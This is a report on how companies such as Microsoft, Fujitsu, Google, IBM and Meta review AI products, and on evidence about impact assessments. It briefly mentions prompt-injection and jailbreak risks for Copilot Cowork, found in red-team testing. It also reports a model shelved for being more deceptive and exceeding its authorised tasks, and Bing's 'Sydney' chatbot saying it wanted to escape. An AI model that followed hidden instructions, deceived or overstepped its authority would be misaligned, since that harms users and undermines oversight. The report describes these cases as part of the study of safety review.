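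Without the number of refusals, a reader can't tell whether approval means much. If reviewers refused none of the 450 Sensitive Use cases, teams might have dropped their worst ideas before submitting them, reviewers might have insisted on changes until every product was acceptable, or reviewers might have approved whatever they received. The published total would be 450 reviews in all three cases.

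Microsoft could publish how many products its reviewers approved without changes, approved with conditions, sent back or refused, and how many times an executive overruled the reviewers. It could do this without naming a customer or revealing an unreleased product. These totals would be more useful than a refusal count alone, which would be easy to misread because a company with careless product teams would have more to refuse.

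### Copilot Cowork and Copilot Health

Microsoft does describe some reviews in detail. Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out office tasks, such as sending emails and arranging meetings, across a customer's Microsoft 365 software. Its ability to act for users led to a Sensitive Use review. The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team and identified these main risks:

- users could trick the agent into ignoring its safeguards;
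- someone could hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads;
- the agent could produce harmful content;
- it could make mistakes or drift away from its task.

The product team tested for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork can access only the files and functions that its user can access. It warns the user when it detects possible hidden instructions, and it labels its output as AI-assisted. It refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. The last safeguard probably matters most to people other than the user, since a manager could otherwise ask Cowork to rank the staff using their emails.

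Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. That exception could be large, because someone who writes "reply to everyone who complained and offer a refund" has arguably approved every email before reading any.

Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but gives no scores and doesn't say what it compared the results with. The company offered Cowork to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

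Copilot Health answers health questions using a person's medical records and data from devices such as fitness trackers. Reviewers from the Office of Responsible AI and the product team worried that it would rely on poor sources and answer without enough information. Microsoft's example is a user who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long flight. A doctor would want to know about the flight, because calf pain after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot.

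The team made the product ask follow-up questions and favour credible sources, using criteria published by the National Academy of Medicine. It shows information written by Harvard Health on more than 500 common conditions and treatments. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries evaluated the product, as did members of the public. In May 2026, Microsoft released it only to selected adults in the United States, because that was the population in its user research.

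Limiting a launch to the people a team has studied is a real restriction that more companies could copy. But neither account separates what the reviewers demanded from what the product team would have done anyway. A team building a health product would surely have thought about reliable sources without a review. To show what the review changed, Microsoft would need to publish the design the team first submitted.

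Microsoft also chose both cases and wrote both accounts. Each ends with a release, and neither mentions a disagreement. They can help other companies set up their own reviews by showing what a review can look like when it goes well, but they can't show what usually happened in the other cases.

### Fujitsu's internal check

Fujitsu is more explicit than Microsoft about stopping projects. Every AI business in the group has to pass an AI Ethics Check, in which employees from technology, business development, human rights and legal departments examine the proposal. Fujitsu says it rejects any business that can't mitigate the risks the reviewers identify. Its description of the check doesn't include the number of rejections.

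Fujitsu created its AI Ethics Office in February 2022. Research, business and legal teams had already been working together on ethics, according to the company's *AI ethics governance makes a prosperous future* (2022), and the office was meant to extend that work across the company. By February 2026, the office was part of an AI Integrity Center that oversees AI risk for the whole group. The office plans strategy, trains employees and reviews AI business.

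In a 2023 white paper, Fujitsu set out how a project moved through the process at that time:

1. At the planning stage, the project manager fills in a risk sheet, which classes the system as low, middle or high risk.
2. A low-risk project goes ahead, and its staff use a self-check sheet during development and operation.
3. The manager of a middle-risk or high-risk project must consult the "Human Centric AI" Working Group, an internal panel of specialists that dates from 2020.
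4. If serious risks remain after the panel has suggested measures, the project may be judged unable to continue and go back for reconsideration.

The first step has the same weakness as Microsoft's questions, because the person who classifies the risk often wants to sell the system. The sheet's questions about specific features limit this, and ticking certain boxes makes the consultation compulsory. A manager could still describe a loan screener as "decision support" and tick fewer boxes.

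Fujitsu has since added to the process. In 2025, it described the AI Ethics Check as deciding whether a project could ethically go ahead, alongside a separate AI Risk Assessment that also covers quality and security. Each region now carries out its own ethics check under an AI Ethics Leader, so that reviewers can allow for local culture and business practice. This should help them notice harms that head office would miss, but one region could also approve a project that another would reject.

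At a meeting in March 2023, Japan's economy ministry asked about the power to stop a project. Fujitsu replied that the head of its AI ethics department also held a post in the legal department, and that the company sometimes suspended development over possible legal or ethical problems. If it discovered the risk when a service was already running and hard to interrupt, it might look for another way to avoid the harm, sometimes with the customer.

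Early review matters because a system can become harder to stop after launch. If a reviewer delays an automated loan screener before launch, the bank can keep using loan officers. A year after launch, the bank may have moved those officers to other jobs, so switching the screener off would leave nobody to read the applications.

### Fujitsu's outside committee

Fujitsu also takes advice from an External Advisory Committee on AI Ethics, which first met in September 2019 and meets twice a year. Its six members have backgrounds in computer science, law, journalism, medicine, consumer affairs and ecology. The chief executive and the non-executive chairman take part in its discussions, and Fujitsu gives the board of directors a summary of the committee's recommendations.

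The committee doesn't review individual systems, so it can't stop one. It advises on how the company should make such decisions. Fujitsu's white paper sets the committee's recommendations beside examples of what the company did, and these are the main ones in the 2023 edition:

| The committee's advice | What Fujitsu says it did |
|---|---|
| Make clear in which fields it is ethical to provide AI, and avoid uses that would clearly do harm (early 2020) | Wrote a Basic Policy for AI Ethics in the 2022 financial year, which allows only uses that don't violate human rights |
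| Hold more discussions with academics, consumer groups and others (2021) | Shared its practices with customer companies and joined outside AI groups |
| Set up objective oversight, for example with an AI Ethics Leader in each department (February 2022) | Introduced a risk check for all AI systems, starting in Japan, and later appointed a leader in each region |
| Let no project move to its next stage without permission (September 2022) | Made consultation compulsory for middle-risk and high-risk projects |

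The committee seems to have had real influence. Before its advice, Fujitsu carried out ethical reviews mainly for sensitive systems, as part of the legal department's contract work. Afterwards, every AI system in the Japanese group had to go through at least a basic check.

Fujitsu adopted some of the advice in a weaker form, though. The committee wanted projects to get permission at each stage, but teams on low-risk projects still check their own work. Fujitsu's reason is that too much review would slow the business down. It also says the Basic Policy should support decisions rather than strongly bind them, because strict rules might ban useful systems. That worry is sensible, but a less binding policy gives an employee who wants to object to a profitable project less to cite.

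In March 2026 Fujitsu published version 1.1 of the white paper, with the committee's latest recommendations and the company's initiatives on newer AI. Fujitsu writes the white paper and chooses the advice that goes into it. The 2023 edition pairs each recommendation with something the company did, so a reader can't tell whether the committee gave other advice that Fujitsu turned down.

### Google, IBM and Meta

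A Google committee once refused a product similar to the loan screener. In 2020, a financial firm wanted Google's cloud division to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. About 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the proposal, according to Dave and Dastin. They thought the system would learn from past lending and repeat its discrimination. The committee then ruled out all deals involving creditworthiness until it could resolve the problem.

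This was a clear refusal and it lost Google business, but it involved only one possible deal with one customer. Google's reviewers had a harder time in 2023 with Bard, the chatbot the company was hurrying to release after the success of ChatGPT.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, by Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg, reports that the head of Google's review team overruled members who had written that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. She told Bloomberg that she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders decided to go ahead with what they called a limited experimental launch, with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

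The *Wired* article *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported in January 2024 that the company was breaking up this central review team. Google's 2025 *Responsible AI Progress Report* describes a process in which teams test models and applications against requirements, and senior executives consider the results before a launch decision.

Each business unit at IBM has a "focal point", an employee trained to spot ethical problems, who handles the simpler cases and passes the difficult ones to an AI Ethics Board of senior employees from across the company. A committee of more senior executives supervises the Board, as the World Economic Forum explained in its 2021 case study of IBM, *Responsible Use of Technology*.

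Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a customer asked IBM for a facial recognition system that could detect fevers and check for masks. The Board refused, reasoning that people could do the checks by hand with less intrusion on privacy. It considered not just whether the system would work but whether the customer needed AI at all, a question many assessment forms would let a team skip.

In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*). Previously, human assessors had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements.

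Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new or complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Internal documents seen by NPR showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Companies have good reason to automate simple reviews, because a specialist who spends all day approving changes to button colours has less time to review chatbots. But the software may approve a change with a serious risk that looks minor on the questionnaire. Suppose it approves 9,000 changes and misses a serious problem in 90 of them, or 1%. As with Microsoft's image tests, a small sample can easily miss rare failures. A random audit of 100 approvals would find none of the 90 about 37% of the time.

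The same is true of Microsoft's quality checks on its automatic routing. At Microsoft, unlike at Meta, software chooses the requirements but people still advise on the cases.

| Company | Who assesses | Who reviews | Who can refuse | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Product team | Assessment teams, plus the Office of Responsible AI for Sensitive Uses | Not clear from its account | Yearly totals and selected cases |
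| Fujitsu | Project manager | Specialists from several departments | The internal ethics check | Its process and selected committee advice |
| Google | Product team | Specialist reviewers, then executives | Senior executives | Progress reports |
| IBM | Project team | The unit's focal point, then the AI Ethics Board | The AI Ethics Board | Its structure and some examples |
| Meta | Product team, by questionnaire | Mostly software, with people for complex cases | Human assessors, in the cases they still handle | Descriptions of its process |

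### When reviewers have real power

Google's two cases suggest that reviewers have the most power when little is at stake for the company. The lending proposal came from one customer, and Google could easily do without it. Bard was a response to the biggest competitive threat Google had faced in years, and leaders weighed the reviewers' objection against other considerations, including the competition.

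Companies sometimes hold back an important product. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

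It probably helped that OpenAI had standards to compare the results with. A reviewer who can show that a product missed an agreed standard has a much stronger case than one who has to persuade executives that it feels unsafe. The executives can still release the product, but they have to lower the standard or admit they are ignoring it. A Microsoft team that sets a maximum gap in approval rates before it tests the loan screener gives its reviewers the same advantage.

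The decision doesn't show that OpenAI's safety staff could have stopped the release against the wishes of its leaders, who may have agreed with them. It was also more a delay than a permanent loss, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A deceptive model is a problem for its maker as well as for others, whereas a screener that wrongly refuses immigrants might do the bank little harm, so the screener's reviewers would have fewer allies.

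Axon, the American maker of Taser stun weapons, shows how little a purely advisory board can do about a product the chief executive wants. Its AI Ethics Board was made up mainly of outside experts. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on police body cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers.

A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop such attacks. Nine members of the board resigned. The *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* says that before the announcement they had urged the company to hold back. Axon paused the project as the resignations became public.

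The board's vote didn't stop the announcement, but the resignations and public criticism seem to have helped stop the project. Resigning worked because the members were well known, had other jobs and could speak freely. A Microsoft employee who resigned over one loan screener would attract much less attention and would lose a salary. Resignation is also a threat that people can carry out only once, and it leaves the company with fewer internal critics.

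Fujitsu's committee is unlikely to end up in the same position because it doesn't vote on products. This protects the relationship, but members may never learn about a product in time to object. A company could get more from such a committee by letting it examine a few high-risk projects each year and publishing an explanation whenever management goes against its advice.

### Should reviewers sit inside product teams?

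Microsoft's responsible AI champions and IBM's focal points work inside the business units whose products they help to check. The reasons for this are mostly practical. Embedded reviewers hear about a product early in its design, when a change takes an afternoon rather than six months. They understand the technology and know which engineer to ask. Microsoft gets ten new cases a day, so a small central office could hardly get to know every product as well.

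Engineers may also be more honest with a colleague than with an inspector. Someone on the loan team might mention over lunch that the test data include hardly any immigrants, but leave it off a form that goes to head office, where it could delay the launch.

The argument against embedding reviewers is that they depend on the people they review. If the vice president who decides a reviewer's promotion is also judged on the launch date, it takes courage to write "not ready". Friendship makes it harder too. A reviewer who has spent a year helping to build a product will tend to see the problems it has solved more clearly than those it still has.

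Microsoft's Council has this conflict at a higher level, since its members both run parts of the business and answer for whether those parts follow the rules. But having senior executives on the Council means its decisions get carried out. A body of ethicists with no budget or staff might reach better conclusions, but the company might not act on them.

A central review team isn't necessarily independent either. The Google employees who objected to Bard belonged to one, and their own manager overruled them. Independence depends more on who sets the reviewers' pay and whom they can appeal to when they are overruled. Banks have dealt with a similar problem by having internal auditors report to a board committee as well as to management, so that an executive can't easily suppress a bad finding.

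The best arrangement is probably to have embedded reviewers help write the assessment and someone outside the product's chain of command approve the release. For a high-risk product, an executive who wanted to overrule that person would have to give written reasons to the board committee. This would add little work, because such disputes should be rare, and the written reasons would be more informative to the board than the number of reviews completed.

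Microsoft has taken a smaller step by updating its whistleblowing policy to cover concerns about AI, which gives reviewers a way to report a concern after they are overruled. But whistleblowing is a drastic response to an ordinary disagreement, such as whether a 12-point gap in approval rates is acceptable, and most reviewers would probably let the release proceed.

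## Do impact assessments change what engineers build?

Impact assessments sometimes change what engineers build, but nobody knows how often. Companies do more of them than they used to, and recent experiments suggest that the right tools help people think of more relevant harms. Researchers have hardly studied whether the finished products do less harm as a result.

### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest summary of the research. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They read every paper themselves, without help from generative AI.

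Researchers have found that developers are more aware of AI ethics than they used to be. Until about 2022, many developers told researchers that fairness or transparency had nothing to do with their work. More recent participants usually recognise these as company priorities, even when ethics isn't part of their job. The best evidence probably comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023 and heard that AI ethics had come to matter more. Most other comparisons over time involve different people, so part of the apparent change may come from who agreed to take part.

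The work has also become more professional. In early studies, developers found biases by accident or discussed them in casual conversation. Since 2023, researchers have found teams that routinely test for fairness, specialised jobs in AI ethics, and employees whose performance targets include documentation.

Training hasn't kept up with the work, and more than 120 of the papers describe people who lack the expertise for it. Some developers tried to make a model fair by deleting the column for sex, which does little if other columns, such as occupation, reveal it. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair. A developer could easily make the same argument for the version of the bank's loan screener that passed the four-fifths test unfairly.

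More than 120 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. The staff who do it often have to work within budgets and deadlines that product teams set, and startups have even less time and money for it.

The tools often don't suit engineers' work. More than 100 papers describe guidelines and software that are too abstract for daily decisions. Fairness toolkits, for example, mostly check a model's predictions and give little help with choosing data or defining the problem. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models. They often couldn't use the public tests for representational harms, such as stereotyping. Some tests didn't measure what they needed, and practical or institutional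 obstacles kept them from using others.

These counts show how common a complaint is, but not how much it affects products. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can explain why a team ignored an assessment, but they can't show what the team would have built without one. Only nine papers included participants from Asia, so the research offers little evidence about a Japanese company such as Fujitsu.

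Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published papers that qualified for inclusion, so they have an interest in how the field is seen. Their Microsoft affiliation is less worrying because their conclusions are unflattering to technology companies.

### A completed form, a changed design and less harm

An assessment can succeed in three ways. The team can complete the form, the team can change the design because of what it wrote, and the new design can do less harm than the old one would have.

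An assessment may identify a harm without leading to a design change, and a design change may not reduce the harm. The loan team might write that the screener will wrongly refuse recent immigrants and then launch it unchanged. Or it might change the screener to consider rent payments, only to find that the bank still refuses many recent immigrants because they rent informally and have no records.

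Sociologists call this kind of gap "decoupling". In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found it in technology companies, where policies, daily practices and results did not match. They note that decoupling between practices and results is more likely when the results are hard to measure, which is true of fairness.

Most research on responsible AI tools doesn't test whether they change what engineers build. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 tools, including checklists, workshop guides and fairness software. Most of the evaluations tested whether people could use the tool, typically through interviews or by watching a few people try it. Few tested whether it changed how anyone developed AI. Fujitsu's tests of its own method likewise checked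 whether people could locate risks, but not whether anyone then altered a system.

An impact assessment form could easily be pleasant to fill in and have no effect on the product. Usability is still worth testing, because people can't benefit from a form they don't understand.

### Why some engineers dismiss assessments

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that coached the data scientists through them. The researchers had planned to improve these materials, but found that the data scientists mostly ignored them.

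One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the data sources, because those helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly responsible. Engineers had heard a lot about AI and race or gender, so they assumed that a project with no obvious connection to either was safe. That would explain why more guidance didn't help, since a clearer form doesn't help someone who thinks it applies only to other people's products.

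The researchers then tried to change engineers' minds with "sticky stories", short accounts of harm designed to be surprising, severe and concrete. In one example, an AI system schedules lift repairs and gives low priority to a lift that only one disabled employee uses. The lift eventually breaks down and traps him for hours.

A language model wrote the stories about each participant's own project. It listed people the developer might overlook, paired them with different types of harm, and wrote a story for each pair. The software then favoured unusual stories, made them more concrete and chose the two most severe.

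The experiment involved 29 people who worked with machine learning. The researchers advertised it as a study of evaluation in general, so that it wouldn't attract only people who already cared about ethics. Each participant assessed their own project against two of the fairness goals in Microsoft's assessment guide. They assessed the first goal without stories. For the second, they saw either ordinary AI-written stories or sticky ones of about the same length.

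| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent, before stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed, before stories | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed, with stories | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm, with stories | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The sticky stories held people's attention. One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that the societal harms in the field were very low. After reading the stories, the participant accepted that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

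It is less clear whether the participants' assessments improved. They listed about one extra harm each, and the researchers had no one judge whether the harms were realistic. The researchers also used overlapping lists of harm types to generate the sticky stories and to count the categories that participants found. Someone who read a story about an unfamiliar type of harm and wrote down something similar would have been counted as finding a new category. The sticky stories were slightly less relevant than the ordinary ones, since some were overly dramatic.

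Two months later, the researchers emailed 25 of the participants to ask whether they had changed anything. Nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had seen ordinary stories reported a concrete change.

This is some of the most direct evidence that thinking about harms can change a design, but it consists of six people's descriptions of their own work. Nobody inspected the products, and people who had taken some action were probably more likely to answer.

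### From a better template to AI assistance

Other researchers have tried to improve the form itself. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) describes a template by researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, the telecoms company's research arm. They based it on the EU's AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST, and the international standard ISO 42001. They then revised it through individual sessions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, until new participants stopped finding significant problems.

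The practitioners had trouble imagining realistic risks under the regulations' categories of organisations, individuals and society. So the final template groups risks by whether they come from the system's capabilities, people's interaction with it, or its wider effects. It also covers the system's intended use, mitigations, benefits and who is responsible.

Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then read a completed report on an AI app for meetings and compared it with a simpler version. They rated the new report more complete and broader in scope, and both versions easy to use.

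The participants were judging a finished report, though, which the researchers had put together from answers by two people who had helped develop the app. The study therefore doesn't show whether a busy team could produce a report that good. The published details of the eight practitioners also match those of eight people who co-designed the template, including their ages and years of experience. That may be a mistake in the table, or the practitioners may have been rating their own work.

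Six participants wanted automated tools to fill in the report. Two of the Nokia researchers, Sanja Šćepanović and Daniele Quercia, later worked on a trial of AI assistance. Other groups were testing similar ideas.

### Do language models find better harms or just more of them?

For familiar products, language models seem to help people find more relevant harms. For a specialised medical system, they helped much less.

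The best evidence on relevance comes from *Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 24 people who work on AI products, none of them privacy experts, to assess the privacy risks of an imaginary product, either a tool that summarises meetings or a social media feature that chooses who sees a post. They randomly gave half of the participants software in which a language model suggested possible uses and risks. The other half followed the same steps in an ordinary document.

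Every participant had to choose three risks, so nobody could score well just by writing a longer list. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the assessments without knowing which ones had involved AI. On a six-point scale, they gave the risks from AI-assisted assessments an average of 5.09 for relevance (roughly "agree"), against 4.06 for the others (roughly "slightly agree"). The risks from AI-assisted assessments also scored higher for severity, at 5.46 against 4.49.

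Presentation may explain part of the difference. The experts also found the AI-assisted descriptions clearer, and good writing can make a risk seem more important. The software was also more interactive than the document. Still, a full-point gap is large, and the experts had no obvious reason to favour one group.

The mitigation plans were weaker. Participants thought their plans would be effective against 78% of the risks they had identified, but the experts gave the plans an average of 3.86 for addressing the risks, just below "slightly agree". AI assistance improved the plans, but people who know little about privacy may still find it easier to recognise a problem than to solve it.

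Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested AI with teams instead of individuals, in ten workshops with 54 participants. Some teams discussed a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and others a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. About half the teams could ask a language model for hints, related incidents or help grouping their ideas.

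| Ideas produced | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

The chatbot teams produced 48% more ideas in total with AI. Half of the extra ideas were benefits, and the number of risks rose by only 20%. People with legal or AI engineering jobs rated the risks from these teams as somewhat more plausible and severe, but no more original.

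For the kidney system, teams with AI identified barely more risks than teams without it, and raters found those risks about as plausible and severe. The teams with AI produced twice as many mitigations, which the raters considered slightly more effective. Govers and colleagues report that AI increased the total number of ideas for this system by 22%, but their published counts give an increase of 41%. The experiment had only ten teams, so one talkative team could shift the totals.

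Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. The risks people thought of more often concerned long-term effects and society, while the AI's suggestions were mostly ways the model could fail. In the loan example, a language model's suggestions might include the risk that the screener misreads an applicant's income, but the team would probably still have to notice that a refused immigrant may end up with an expensive lender.

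Participants often turned to the AI when they ran out of ideas or time. One said people became "less critical of what the tool said" when they used it under pressure. This is a concern because product teams have tighter deadlines than workshop volunteers.

The chatbot teams with AI were also less anxious afterwards and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. This may have been justified, since they had thought of more mitigations. But they had also listed more than twice as many benefits, and being more comfortable with the chatbot doesn't necessarily mean they had assessed it better.

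Both trials used GPT-4.1. Newer models are more capable, so AI might now help more with specialised systems. But repeating the trials with a better model wouldn't show whether assessments change designs, because the products were hypothetical and nobody built them.

### Why assessments often change so little

Better assessments will have little effect if companies ignore them. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom were current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They approached more than 150, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews suggest several reasons why companies might ignore assessments, and these reasons probably reinforce one another.

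Late timing is the simplest obstacle. Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before launch, when there was little time to change it. Staff who joined at the design stage had better experiences, and their suggestions could shape the product. But teams that ask for advice early may also care more about ethics, and such teams might have listened at any stage.

Ethics staff also usually lacked the authority to require changes, so they relied on diplomacy. One described having to contact engineers often enough to get things done but not so often as to annoy them. Others avoided words such as "fairness" and offered to help make "a better product" instead. This sometimes worked, but the results depended on who was on the team. Staff could also lose the relationships they had built when the company reorganised, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

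Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That group would include an auditor who had 50 recommendations implemented and one rejected, so the share of recommendations that companies implement would be more informative.

Career risk discourages people from objecting. Companies tend to reward employees for launches, revenue and user numbers, and it is hard to get credit for preventing harm. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who would have to blow the whistle, with no protection. Interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work. It is hard to know whether these personal accounts are typical, because people with bad experiences may be more willing to talk or more afraid to.

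The evidence for box-ticking is the most direct, because Nahar and colleagues watched it happen. Many participants in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also feared that their work was turning into paperwork. Deng's team compares this to the period after the United States passed anti-discrimination laws, when companies set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good conduct, even where the treatment of employees hadn't changed. AI assessments could likewise be accepted as evidence of good conduct without changing what engineers build if regulators or customers ask only whether a company has done one.

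If engineers tick boxes because they can't see how their product could hurt anyone, sticky stories might help. If the problem is that engineers lack authority, they need a different remedy, because an engineer who is completely convinced by a story could still be overruled to meet a launch date. The story experiment couldn't test this second explanation because participants assessed their own projects in a research session with no manager in the room.

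Ethics staff's lack of authority probably matters most. If they could delay a launch, product teams would have a good reason to consult them early and to take the form seriously. Objecting would also be less risky if it were part of someone's job. This conclusion rests mainly on interviews, and a company could test it by letting ethics staff delay some launches but not others.

### How to find out whether assessments reduce harm

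The evidence is much stronger for completed forms than for anything that happens afterwards.

| Outcome | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A completed form | Many studies report that companies do this more often, and small trials show that AI can improve the content. |
| A changed design | Ethics staff and a few engineers describe changes they have made or seen, and companies publish selected examples. |
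| Less harm in the world | Hardly any. Researchers have mostly measured opinions, time spent and the quality of the assessments. |

Measuring changes in design wouldn't be very hard. A company could save each product's plans before the assessment and again at launch, then ask outside experts to compare them. It would also need plans from similar products that weren't assessed, because designs change for many other reasons.

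It is harder to measure whether assessments reduce harm. Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education and medicine, where researchers run randomised trials of new teaching methods and treatments. A company should not skip the review of a dangerous product for the sake of an experiment, but it could add a step to the normal assessment for a random half of its products, such as early meetings with the people the product will affect.

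The trial would have to be large. Suppose 5% of products cause a serious incident in their first year, and the extra meetings would cut this to 2.5%. The company would need about 900 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in its latest reporting year, so it might have enough. Engineers take what they learn from one product to the next, so it would be sensible to assign whole teams to each group, but the trial would then need more products.

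Someone outside the teams would have to count the harms in the same way for both groups. Engineers who have thought hard about a problem are more likely to look for it and report it, so a good assessment could appear to make a product worse. For loan screeners, the outside evaluator could use the random-sample lending described earlier to count wrongful refusals.

A company with fewer products could introduce assessments in one division first and compare the change there with the change in a similar division without them, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose wrongful refusals of recent immigrants fell from 30% to 20% in the first division and from 30% to 26% in the second. The estimated effect would be six percentage points, *(30 − 20) − (30 − 26) = 6*, because refusals would probably have fallen by four points anyway. This assumes that the two divisions would otherwise have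 improved by the same amount, which would not hold if the company started with its keenest division, as it might want to.

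## What happened when conduct and principles diverged?

Companies have responded in very different ways when their conduct conflicted with their principles. In five well-known cases from 2022 to 2025, Microsoft withdrew features from sale, reportedly skipped a safety review, and cut off part of a military customer's service; Google deleted the pledge at issue; and Meta's staff had approved the conduct. Each time, mostly researchers, users, journalists or former employees drew attention to the problem.

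### Microsoft withdraws facial analysis

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard. The same day, it announced that Azure Face, a service other companies pay to use in their own products, would stop guessing people's emotions, gender and age from their faces. Microsoft also withdrew features that detected smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

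The relevant goal was A3, fit for purpose. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) explained that scientists don't agree on how to define emotions, and that inferences about them may not hold across regions or groups. Someone who scowls at a screen may be angry or just concentrating.

That argument is weaker for makeup or a smile, which are visible. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gives another reason that applies to all the withdrawn features: customers could use them to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

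Microsoft kept several related uses:

| Feature | After the change |
|---|---|
| Emotion, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup | Customers can't buy it, but Microsoft still uses it in accessibility apps such as Seeing AI, which describes the world to blind people |
| Recognising who someone is, or checking that two pictures show the same person | Customers must apply and explain their use |
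| Finding a face in a picture and detecting glasses, blur or head angle | Customers don't need approval |

The exception for Seeing AI doesn't fit well with the scientific argument. If software can't reliably tell an employer that a job applicant is nervous, it can't reliably tell a blind user that a friend is sad. But the blind user can ask the friend, and nobody loses a job over the mistake. So the exception makes more sense as a judgement about misuse, which Microsoft can control better in its own app than in thousands of customers' products. Microsoft also didn't rule out reading emotions by other means, such as from a voice, but it promised to examine all such systems carefully.

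Hill (2022) reports in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* that activists and academics had objected to this kind of software for years. The Standard therefore didn't reveal the problem, though it may still have caused the withdrawal. Outside criticism also helped shape the Standard. In March 2020, an academic study of speech recognition across the industry found that error rates for some Black speakers were nearly double those for white speakers. Microsoft then realised that its testing before release had not covered enough kinds of speech. It hired a sociolinguist, looked for more varied data, and wrote what it had learned into the Standard.

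Most likely, critics identified the problem and the Standard gave Microsoft's staff a reason and a procedure for acting on it. This is still the clearest of the five cases in which a principle changed a product, because Microsoft tied the change to a particular goal and any customer could check that the features were gone. The cost of the decision is harder to determine, since Microsoft didn't announce how many customers used the features or how much they paid.

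### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. According to Microsoft, when a model reaches agreed capability thresholds, the board reviews it before its first release or its deployment in a product.

In November 2022, a user in India reported disturbing replies from a chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. Soon afterwards, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and wrote that it wanted to escape. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020, which did not make clear which model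 the Indian users had been talking to.

In a June 2024 *New York Times* story that the NZ Herald also carried, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, said some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing in the Indian tests contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft started the tests without the board's approval. He added that the board learned of them from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

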